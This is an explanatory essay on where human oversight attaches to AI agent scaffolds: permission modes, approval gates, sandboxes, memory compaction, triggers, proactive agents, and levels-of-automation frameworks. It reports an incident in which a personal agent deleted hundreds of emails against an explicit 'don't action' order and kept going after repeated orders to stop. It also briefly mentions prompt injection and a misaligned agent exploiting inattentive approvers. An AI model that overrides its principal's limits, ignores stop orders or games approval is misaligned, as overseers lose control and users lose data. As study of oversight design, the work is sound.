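# Where human oversight should sit as scaffolding turns AI models into persistent agents

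## How does a loop with tools turn a model that answers into an agent that acts?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns the model's text into actions. The model itself only takes in and returns text. The software runs commands, edits files or sends emails according to what the model has written, then calls the model again with the results. The best-documented agents write and repair code, but the same design can be used to book travel or answer customers. Some agents, called persistent agents, also keep memory and goals between sessions, and a timer or an outside event can start them without a request from a person.

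Human oversight of an agent means whatever people do to keep its actions within what they intended, such as approving an action before it happens, watching a run and stopping it if needed, or reading the record afterwards. All of this takes attention, and a single request can set off hundreds of actions, so people have to choose where to look. Airline pilots and chemical plant operators have faced a similar choice for decades, and researchers have studied how they fared. Applying that research to agents requires knowing what the software does between a person's request and the finished work, because a person can only step in where the software allows it.

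### The model on its own

The prompt is everything the model receives for one answer: the standing instructions, the user's question, and any accompanying documents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call to the model can hold, counting both input and output.

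The model then stops running, and the next call has only the text sent with it. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call.

Given the error message from a failing test, a model can return a diagnosis and perhaps corrected code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that without tools, the model can only respond with text. A person then has to paste the correction into the file, run the test again and come back with any new error. That person takes every action and, without trying to, also provides all the oversight, because no change reaches the file unless they make it.

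### Tool calls and the loop

A tool call is a structured request from the model that software turns into a real action. The prompt lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a directory to run it in and a time limit. The model only produces text, and when that text contains a request in the right format, the software reads it and runs the command.

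The software that does this is the scaffold. It feeds the model context, runs the tools and determines when to call the model again. Many engineers say "harness" for the same thing, including Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and define an agent as a model plus a harness. At the centre of a scaffold sits the agent loop:

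```
context = instructions + list of tools + the user's task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output               # the run is over
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run(tool call)     # the step that touches the world
        add result to context
    if the turn limit or budget is used up:
        stop
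```

Real scaffolds can be nearly this simple. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, consists of roughly 100 lines of Python around a loop like this one and a single tool, a command shell. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, fall in the same range as those of scaffolds a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models and dates. The extra code in the larger scaffolds mostly manages permissions, recovers from errors, controls costs and provides ways to add new tools.

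### One task, followed through

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a run that starts with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source file. At the start, the context holds the scaffold's instructions, the tool definitions and the prompt, but none of the code yet.

The model's first output is a call to the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the printed result, three failures, to the context. On the second pass, the model calls the file-reading tool on auth.ts and its test file, and the scaffold returns the contents of both. The context now contains both the failures and the code behind them. The third output contains an edit to auth.ts and another `npm test`. The scaffold changes the file on disk and runs the tests, and the three that failed now pass. On the fourth pass, the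 model writes a short statement that it has fixed the bug and calls no tool. The loop ends and control returns to the user.

Nobody programmed that sequence. The model generated each step from the text accumulated so far, and a different error message at the first step would have led to different later steps. The person wrote one sentence and got five tool calls with very different effects. Two read files, two ran the project's code, and one changed something that would still be there the next day.

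The scaffold ended the run because the model's output contained no tool call. It did not check that the tests had passed, and the model could have produced the same final sentence without running them. Some scaffolds do check. Barbaste and colleagues describe one, Hermes, that rejects a final answer if the run has changed code without fresh evidence that the code works. Another, Aider, checks each round of edits for errors and sends the model back to repair them, up to three times by default. Most of the eleven scaffolds accept the model's final answer without such checks.

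Turn limits, spending caps and checks for repeated tool calls can end a run earlier. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, stops at 100 turns unless the user changes the limit, and it aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, asks the user whether to continue after three identical calls in a row. Anthropic lets developers cap turns and spending, but sets neither cap by default. With a cap of two turns, the run on auth.ts would have stopped just before the edit.

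During a long run, the context keeps growing, and when it nears the limit of the window, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. For example, if a user began by telling the agent to leave the production database alone, the summary could omit that rule, because it is text in the context like any other. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts again with every request.

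### From ReAct to current scaffolds

The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They took a fixed language model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and showed it a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and the observations that followed. In their notation the agent at step *t* has a context

*c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*)

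made up of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and it picks the next action from a distribution π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*). ReAct's addition was to enlarge the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is language. A thought counts as an action that changes nothing outside and only lengthens the context, where it can steer later steps.

For questions answered from Wikipedia, ReAct gave the model three outside actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer, which ended the loop. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points above that of systems trained on the game. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it did slightly worse than the same model reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%). In one frequent failure, the model kept repeating the same thought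 and action. Repetition checks in today's scaffolds are meant to catch this.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's good results. In its experiments, the results came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and interleaving thought with action contributed nothing. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of making models plan, but a weaker objection to the loop, because an agent that has to act on a file it hasn't read needs a way to get its contents, however well it plans.

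In spring 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT popularized the loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks. By default, AutoGPT asked for the user's permission before running each command, but a "continuous" option removed that step.

Since then, much of the engineering has shifted to what surrounds the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that many of the largest gains in reliability came from additions such as stored project knowledge, written procedures and stricter formats for tools, while the model could stay the same. The resulting designs vary a good deal. The 13 open-source coding scaffolds in Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) have between 0 and 37 tools, and their control logic ranges from a fixed sequence of steps to a search over many possible sequences. The word "agent" is used loosely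 for all of these, so it is hard to infer what a product can do unasked just from knowing that it contains one.

### Autonomy as a setting

Nearly every scaffold can prompt a person for input between the model's output and the line of code that runs the tool call, and a setting determines whether it does. AutoGPT's "continuous" option is the simplest example of such a setting.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the number of questions the user sees during the earlier run on auth.ts would depend on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, so the user would see up to three questions, one for the edit and two for `npm test`. If the user has told the scaffold always to allow `npm test`, only the question about the edit remains. (Authority granted in advance for a whole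 class of actions is a standing permission.) The "accept edits" mode allows the edit and asks about the two test runs. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, who sees no routine questions. Another mode skips the classifier's review as well. The model and the task are the same in every mode, and the steps the model takes could be the same too.

Other scaffolds have similar ranges. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one for Codex, Barbaste and colleagues describe one for Gemini CLI, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes one for AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

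| Scaffold | Asks a person most often | In between | Asks a person least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Accept edits | Auto (a classifier reviews), or bypass (almost everything runs) |
| Codex | Untrusted: asks before any command outside a trusted set | On-request: asks before leaving the sandbox | Never |
| Gemini CLI | Default: a dialog for each tool call | Auto-edit: file edits run, commands prompt | YOLO: everything runs |
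| AutoGen | Always: after every step | Terminate: asks about ending | Never |

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, but interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. An update to the scaffold therefore changed the usual reviewer from a person to a program. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations that apply Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

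Cihon and colleagues scored autonomy by reading code, without running any agent. In seven of ten applications built on AutoGen, at least the working agents were set never to consult a person, and eight of the ten applications could execute arbitrary code. They acknowledge that code alone does not settle whether an agent that needs permission for each mouse click is more autonomous than one that needs it once, after a long search, since both have a person in the loop. Even under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent can continue by itself after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. An agent that talks to its user may also have other agents working under it that never do. So even when the configuration includes a person, a reviewer still has to find out what reaches that person.

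Autonomy also depends on the model's abilities and habits. A scaffold that never stops to ask the user does little for a model that cannot get from an error message to a working edit. The scaffold shapes some of the model's habits through the prompt. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to carry on without asking clarifying questions, and Bolin notes that Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask for permission to run a command. Such instructions work only as far as the model follows them, but the scaffold can also enforce rules in code. If the user has forbidden a tool outright, Claude Code blocks the call in every mode, whatever the model has written.

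OpenAI separates the approval policy, which governs when Codex must ask for permission, from the sandbox, a restricted environment that governs what its commands can reach. The two can be set independently. An agent that never asks for permission still cannot change a file if its sandbox allows only reading. With the sandbox off, the same agent can do anything the user's own account can do.

### Where oversight can attach

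A person can oversee an agent's actions through approval or veto, among other ways. Approval means that an action waits for a yes, and the point where the agent waits is an approval gate. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call it a human-in-the-loop checkpoint, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Veto means that an action goes ahead unless somebody says no. For example, a Claude Code user can veto a tool call in progress by pressing Escape. If the person is away, the agent waits at an approval gate but carries on under veto.

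Monitoring means watching the agent as it works. The monitor can be a person or a program, and it can block a step, stop the run or raise an alarm. Auditing means examining a record of the work afterwards. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. Codex can send a log of approvals and tool results to a company's own systems, but only if someone switches that on. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes has no append-only audit log, which would accept new entries but never alter old ones.

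The places where these can attach are all visible in the loop:

```
context = instructions + tools + task    <-- the goal
repeat:
    output = model(context)              <-- the plan, if the model writes one
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                    <-- the finished output
    for each tool call in output:        <-- the tool call, before it runs
        result = run(tool call)          <-- the limits of the environment
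        add result to context            <-- the tool result, before the model reads it
```

A person first sets the goal by stating the task and ruling things out, and can also cap turns or spending. Luo and Leon-Garcia would go further and define a "behavioral envelope" of permitted actions for a whole application. The surrounding software would enforce it, so compliance would not depend on the agent's own restraint.

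Planning is optional, but the scaffold can require it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions edits stay blocked until the user approves it. Approval also switches the session to another mode. The user can keep reviewing each edit, or can approve the plan and start auto mode with one keystroke, in which case approving the plan replaces approving individual edits.

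Most scaffolds put their approval gates at the tool call, when the model has written out the exact action but the scaffold has not yet carried it out. Developers can also attach a hook, a small program of their own that inspects the call and can change or block it. A refusal does not normally end the run. The scaffold returns the refusal as the call's result, and the model then typically tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed. If nobody is present to answer, the scaffold needs a default. For example, when another program runs Claude Code unattended with no permission mode set, Claude Code denies any call that requires approval and has not been approved in advance.

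The tool result is easier to overlook because the action is already over by then. But results can carry text from web pages, files and other people's messages, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them for the model to follow, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that scans each result before it enters the context. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the program adds a warning to treat it with suspicion.

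Ordinary review happens after the output is finished, when a colleague reads the changed code or an editor reads the draft. How much a reviewer can still do depends on what the run affected. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic states that this does not cover remote systems such as databases and deployments.

The limits of the environment apply to every action, whether or not anyone is watching. They include the sandbox and the credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys within the agent's reach. By default, Codex has no network access on a user's machine and can write only in the current project and temporary folders. In OpenAI's cloud version, the secrets a user supplies are available during setup, but the scaffold removes them before the agent starts. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell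 tool that Codex itself provides, so any tool the user connects from elsewhere has to enforce its own limits. Pi, another of the eleven scaffolds in *Harness Engineering*, has no built-in sandbox because its developers argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

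## How do memory and triggers let an agent start work unasked?

The run on auth.ts began when a user typed a sentence and ended when control returned to that user. The steps in between were automatic, but a person was there at both ends. A persistent agent can do without that person, because its scaffold wraps a second loop around the agent loop:

```
repeat for as long as the agent exists:
    wait for a user's message, a timer or an event    # the trigger
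    context = instructions + tools + standing goals
              + notes from memory + whatever arrived
    run the agent loop
    save notes for next time
```

The model still stops between calls and retains nothing, so "always on" describes the scaffold. But the part of the context that used to hold the user's task can now hold a calendar alert, a price change, or just a general instruction to look for something useful.

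OpenAI moved to this design in little more than a year. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, a team member said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users still initiated every task, and that in future the agent should act without being asked. Next came Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that did research in the background and gave users a daily set of updates, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported at its launch. In September 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots brought ordinary consumers agents that take actions as well as doing research.

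### Notes, retrieval and compaction

The simplest memory is a text file. During a session the model writes a line such as "the user prefers morning flights", the scaffold saves it, and a later session starts with that line in the context. The agent can then continue a project for weeks without the user explaining it again. Repeating the explanation was tedious, but it gave users a chance to restate what they wanted and perhaps notice that it had changed.

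Users used to have some say in what ChatGPT remembered. In June 2026, a background process that writes and updates memory automatically replaced the list of saved memories, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026). ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own test of factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%, so it still fails to recall about one fact in six correctly. A new dot starts with context from this memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so it may act on things its user told ChatGPT months earlier for another purpose.

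Notes soon outgrow the context window, so the scaffold has to select from them. It can insert some files every time. For the rest, the scaffold or the model searches for passages with matching words or a similar meaning, and the best matches go into the context. In Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations, and it can act on a detail that the user mentioned only once.

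A person briefing a human assistant decides which facts matter for the job. With retrieval, the selection depends on a search ranking, and a note that ranks too low has no effect on the run, even if it is a prohibition. Looking things up can be harder for the user. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that search did not cover the conversation with his dot, so he had to scroll back through the day to find anything again.

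Compaction, the summarising of a nearly full context, lets a run continue far past the length of the context window. In a long run it happens repeatedly, so later summaries are partly summaries of earlier ones. The user would otherwise have to open a new session and state the task and its limits again, but with compaction the model restates them, and the user may never see the wording.

### The OpenClaw inbox

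On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described what happened when OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, worked on her email. It had handled a small "toy" inbox well for weeks. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots of the chat. The agent ran commands to trash mail in bulk, including everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that". She had sent two more orders to stop by 6:03, but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails,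 according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, since Anthropic warns of the same failure in Claude Code, and it would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks on a smaller inbox. But the evidence for it is her own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the explanation to her, and CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that the documents it reviewed do not independently confirm it.

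A commenter suggested another possible explanation, that Yue's setup also contained instructions to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. Both explanations could be true. If such an instruction survived in a file that the scaffold reinserts, it would have stayed intact while her prohibition, which was only in the chat, was summarised. The summary may also have kept the prohibition in a vaguer form, as the technology site 3DTested supposes. The agent later admitted that it had violated her instruction, but this is weak evidence about what was in the context earlier, since a model can produce a fitting apology from the complaint alone. Settling this would require the text that the model received after compaction, but the screenshots show only the chat.

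Compaction probably explains how the deletions began, but it does little to explain why they continued. It normally replaces the older part of a conversation, and Yue's orders to stop were at most a few minutes old, so they probably failed for another reason. The scaffold may have held new messages back until the current run finished, or the model may have received them and carried on anyway.

Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. Text in that file survives compaction, as 3DTested points out, but the model still has to follow the rule.

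### Triggers, background runs and helpers

Yue had started the job herself, so she was paying attention when it went wrong. With a trigger, nobody has to start the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes Scheduled Tasks, which run once, repeat on a timer or in response to an event, or watch for changes. For example, ChatGPT can check a set of dashboards each morning and send a summary of what has changed. Because the user gives the order only once, nobody has to decide each morning whether the task is still worth doing, and the agent will keep doing it after it is no longer needed.

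Event triggers also take the choice of timing away from the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected app. The user specifies in advance what to follow and what to do with matching updates. People who type a request have normally read the email or seen the bug report first, but an agent started by an event trigger may have dealt with the email before its user knows it exists.

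Anyone who can cause the triggering event can start the agent. Sometimes this is intended. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team can place in Slack, a workplace chat service, to respond to incoming requests. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward it messages they want help with.

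Once started, the agent can work without a person nearby. OpenAI's Codex Cloud gives each coding task an isolated workspace on the company's servers, where work can continue while the user's computer is asleep. Someone running an agent in a terminal window might notice an odd command and press Escape. This unplanned safeguard disappears when the work moves to the cloud, unless the user deliberately opens a progress view.

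An agent can also start other agents. It does this through a tool call that describes a task in plain words. The scaffold runs a new agent loop on that task, with a separate context, and returns the new agent's final answer as the tool's result. Several of these agents can work at once, each with a whole context window for its part. Since October 2026, GPT-6 Pro has been able to split a task among several agents this way. Voorhees uses a manual version. When an idea grows into a full project, he moves it to a separate Codex thread and leaves his dot to manage it.

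When an agent uses helpers, a model takes over from the user both writing the request and reading the answer. A limit the user set for the first agent reaches a helper only if the model copies it into the task or the scaffold adds it to every context. In GPT-6 Pro, the user can follow the agents' progress and open completed tasks to see what each one did, but the agents continue working whether or not the user checks.

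### What Dots and Muse do

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns its user's preferences and standards as they work together. Voorhees's dot started with only its virtual computer and asked for access to other tools as tasks required them. He liked the pace of these requests, which let him get comfortable with granting more access.

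When the user is busy elsewhere, the dot reads through the connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to read-only tools, so the dot cannot change anything in the apps at this stage. The dot sends the user a message about what it finds, and it can now also text some users in the United States. Users can write custom rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user.

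*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner. It checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. The user makes both of these decisions, but the dot starts the task without being asked.

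Muse, which came out three weeks before Dots, is more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user gives Muse a goal, and Muse helps turn it into a plan and then works on it by itself, even after the user closes the app. This work can include filling in forms and negotiating. The user chooses how much Muse may do in each connected service, such as whether it can only read email or also send it.

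Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same virtual machine. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when necessary. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes that the system distinguishes read access from write access. Meta also gives users a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

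These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their products. The companies say both agents can read a great deal without asking, but ask before sending anything out or spending money. By then, the agent has already picked a problem, looked into it and prepared an answer. The user can reject the answer but doesn't see the problems the agent passed over.

OpenAI left Dots off by default for enterprise customers at launch. By December, it had turned them on by default, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

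### Whose initiative is it?

Reynar repeats one of OpenAI's examples, in which an early tester had failed to bill a publication for his work. Without being asked, his dot found the omission and drafted an invoice, which it sent after he agreed.

Something must have made the scaffold call the model while he was busy with other things. It was probably the routine background research, because a forgotten invoice causes no event, such as an incoming email, that could trigger a call. The dot also needed information from connected apps or stored notes to infer that he had done the work and not billed for it. Finally, it had a goal, which may have been a specific one about his business or only the general wish for help that comes with setting up a dot.

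Lastly, the model had to produce this suggestion. Given the same context, another model might have reported nothing. Both training and the scaffold's instructions can make a model more likely to offer help beyond the request, and their effects are hard to separate from outside. Even Yue, who had gone through her agent's files deleting such instructions, could not tell whether one was still influencing it.

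Without any one of these there would have been no invoice, but each determined something different. The trigger determined when the model ran, and the tester's connected apps and notes determined what it could find. The goal ruled some kinds of help in or out. The model's output singled out the invoice from the other unresolved items in a freelancer's accounts.

Arguably, the tester still took the initiative, but did so in advance when he created the dot, connected his accounts and let it work in the background. People who set up a direct debit do not think the bank has taken the initiative when a payment leaves their account. According to OpenAI's help page, users choose what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time, which supports this reading. This view is also useful because it keeps responsibility with the people who build and deploy agents, who might otherwise claim that the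 agent decided.

This works well for the morning dashboard check, where the user specified both when to act and what to do, but badly for Ortiz's case. She had long been sceptical of agents and had no task in mind to delegate when she opened the Dots tab more or less at random and completed the setup. Without entering anything else, she began to get notifications about things the dot had flagged, and some of them amazed her.

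She did delegate the choice of task, but the model still made that choice. OpenAI set out to build a system that does this. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo compared the company's aim to the human assistants of wealthy people, who anticipate what their employers need. Those assistants get credit for initiative even though someone else hired them, briefed them and gave them the keys.

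The delegation view is right about who authorised the work, and the other view is right about who chose it, whether or not the model wants anything. The choice matters for oversight because typing a request used to make a person consider, at least briefly, whether the task should happen at all. Whether the user could have named the task beforehand is a rough guide to how much of that consideration remains. In the dashboards example, the user did name it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. A user might have foreseen that kind of task, but not the particular occasion. Ortiz could not have named either the kind of task or the occasion.

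In her case, the closest thing to a standing goal came from OpenAI, which built Dots to look for ways to help. Which matters her dot raised depended partly on instructions and training she had no say in.

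## What do levels of automation measure, and where do AI agents fall on them?

Ortiz's dot could search her apps and choose what to raise with her, but dots ask before they send anything out, so "autonomous" describes how it searches but not how it sends.

Engineers had the same difficulty in the 1970s with unmanned undersea vehicles. An operator on a ship could not steer every movement of a mechanical arm through murky water over a delayed link, so a computer had to take over part of the work, and designers needed a way to say how much. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the form that later papers usually give, it runs roughly as follows:

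| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole job |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation after a yes | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and waits a set time before taking it | Can veto in that time |
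| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges that the person should know | Learns what the computer selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The scale mixes two quantities. Up to level 6, it mostly measures who has the authority to act. The important step is from level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's authority stays the same, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

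Claude Code in Manual mode is at level 5 for most edits and commands. In auto mode it acts and shows its work as it goes, which is roughly level 7. Level 6 would require the scaffold to hold each call for a set time so the user could stop it, so having an Escape key isn't enough. An unattended run that only writes to a log is closer to level 8.

A dot can occupy several levels in one evening, so no single level describes the whole agent well. It is at level 9 when it reads through connected apps and mentions only some of what it finds. In the dinner demonstration, it was at level 3 when it offered two deliveries and at level 5 when it waited for approval of the order.

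### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so one system can have a different setting for each stage. Later researchers use "degree of automation" for the combined measure of how many stages the machine covers and how fully it covers each.

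The stages correspond fairly well to parts of a scaffold.

| Stage | Where it happens in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Search and file-reading tools, connected apps, the event that woke the agent |
| Analysing it | Assembly of the context: which notes the scaffold retrieves, what compaction keeps, how the model interprets the result |
| Selecting an action | The plan, if there is one, and the tool call that the model writes |
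| Carrying it out | The scaffold running the tool call |

The four stages fit agents imperfectly in two ways. A model can interpret an error message and choose the repair in a single output, so no clear line separates analysis from selection. A person who wants to check the interpretation first has to set the scaffold to request it, which is roughly what plan mode in Claude Code does. Reading a file also takes a tool call, which the model has to select and the scaffold has to run, so all four stages recur within the first one. For oversight, it is usually more useful to apply the stages to the whole task, so that in the run on auth.ts the file reads count as gathering information and the edit as carrying out an action.

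Even so, the division shows where a failure arose. Yue had asked for an approval gate late in the process, before any deletion. If her explanation of her lost inbox is right, the gate was removed earlier, in the automated analysis stage, when compaction dropped her order to wait.

The 2000 paper also gives a procedure for choosing levels. For each function, the designer identifies the stages involved and picks a provisional level for each stage. The designer then revises these levels based on the primary criterion, which is how they would affect the people who work with the system, including their workload, skills, readiness to check the machine and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing now and what it will do next). A further revision applies secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

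Parasuraman and his co-authors put the human effects of automation first because they think automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. Most people judging an AI agent would probably start with reliability instead. Experiments have to test whether more automation makes supervisors worse at their job, and the procedure depends on the quality of that evidence.

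### An invoice agent in three configurations

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, with a bookkeeper in charge. The firm could have the bookkeeper choose what to pay, have the bookkeeper confirm the agent's choices, or let the agent pay small bills by itself. The ten levels best suit the selection of an action, so the other stages are rated only as low, medium or high.

| Stage | Bookkeeper chooses | Bookkeeper confirms | Agent pays small bills |
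|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: the bookkeeper opens the mail and uploads each invoice | High: the agent searches the inbox | High: the agent searches the inbox |
| Analysing it | Medium: the agent lists every mismatch between invoice, order and supplier record | High: the agent settles mismatches itself and writes a one-line summary | High: the agent settles mismatches itself |
| Selecting an action | Level 2: the agent offers "pay", "hold" and "query" with no preference | Level 5: the agent proposes a payment and waits for a yes | Level 7 up to $5,000, level 5 above it |
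| Carrying it out | High: the agent instructs the bank | High: the agent instructs the bank | High: the agent instructs the bank |

The firm could truthfully tell its auditor that all three have a human in the loop and that in all three the agent executes every payment automatically.

Suppose a forged invoice for $4,800 arrives with a regular supplier's name and a new bank account number. The bookkeeper who chooses has the invoice open and a list that includes the changed account. The bookkeeper who only confirms may just see a question about paying a familiar supplier a plausible sum, if the agent has treated the new account as a routine update. Clicking yes then also approves the new account number, which no one has considered. When the agent pays small bills alone, the bookkeeper reads about the payment in a report after the money has gone.

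The agent may also fail to find a genuine invoice. When a bookkeeper opens the mail, the bookkeeper knows the invoice came. In the other two configurations nobody knows, and a stricter approval rule would not help, because the agent never proposes a payment for anyone to approve.

Sheridan made a related point to air traffic specialists in an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site. He argued that keeping operators in the loop is not a binary choice and that the debate is really about which level of automation to use. The invoice example suggests that the level alone doesn't determine how much a person can catch. For a $6,000 bill, the setup where the bookkeeper confirms payments and the one where the agent pays small bills are both at level 5, but what the bookkeeper can catch depends on what the two earlier stages have left visible.

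Adding more terms for the human's position relative to the loop has not helped much. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, examines a scheme from his own employer, the US Federal Aviation Administration, that sorts future air taxis by whether a human is within, on or over the loop. A human on the loop supervises actively and can take full control, while a human over the loop monitors passively until the automation calls for help. Kaliardos asks where active monitoring ends and passive monitoring begins, and points out that alerts could exist in all three categories. Many current aircraft seem to fit more than one category, since pilots engage the automation, take direct control when needed and respond to its alerts.

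### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The model, the tools and the request stay the same, and only the arrangement between user and agent changes. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
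|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests queries and summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work. The agent reads reports, the user analyses data and can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's views on the plan and the references. The user can pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over. |
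| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It stops for logins and access keys, and to confirm the report format it has picked. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log or shut everything off. |

Because the same agent can run at any of the five levels, Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

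The paper lists open questions for each level, including several about approvers. How can a developer keep users from approving everything without reading it? How could anyone detect a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its user does not share, that exploits an inattentive user to win approval for increasingly risky actions? And how can an agent reliably know which actions are serious enough to need approval? If it misjudges a consequential action as trivial, it won't request approval, and even a diligent user will have no chance to review it. The invoice agent's $5,000 threshold avoids relying on the model's judgement, but it let the forged bill through.

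For observers, Feng and his co-authors ask what monitoring tools would help users know when to press the emergency off-switch, and how the switch should work. Yue knew she wanted her agent to stop, but she had to run to another computer to stop it. Feng and his co-authors accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it may suit closed environments, or material so complicated that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

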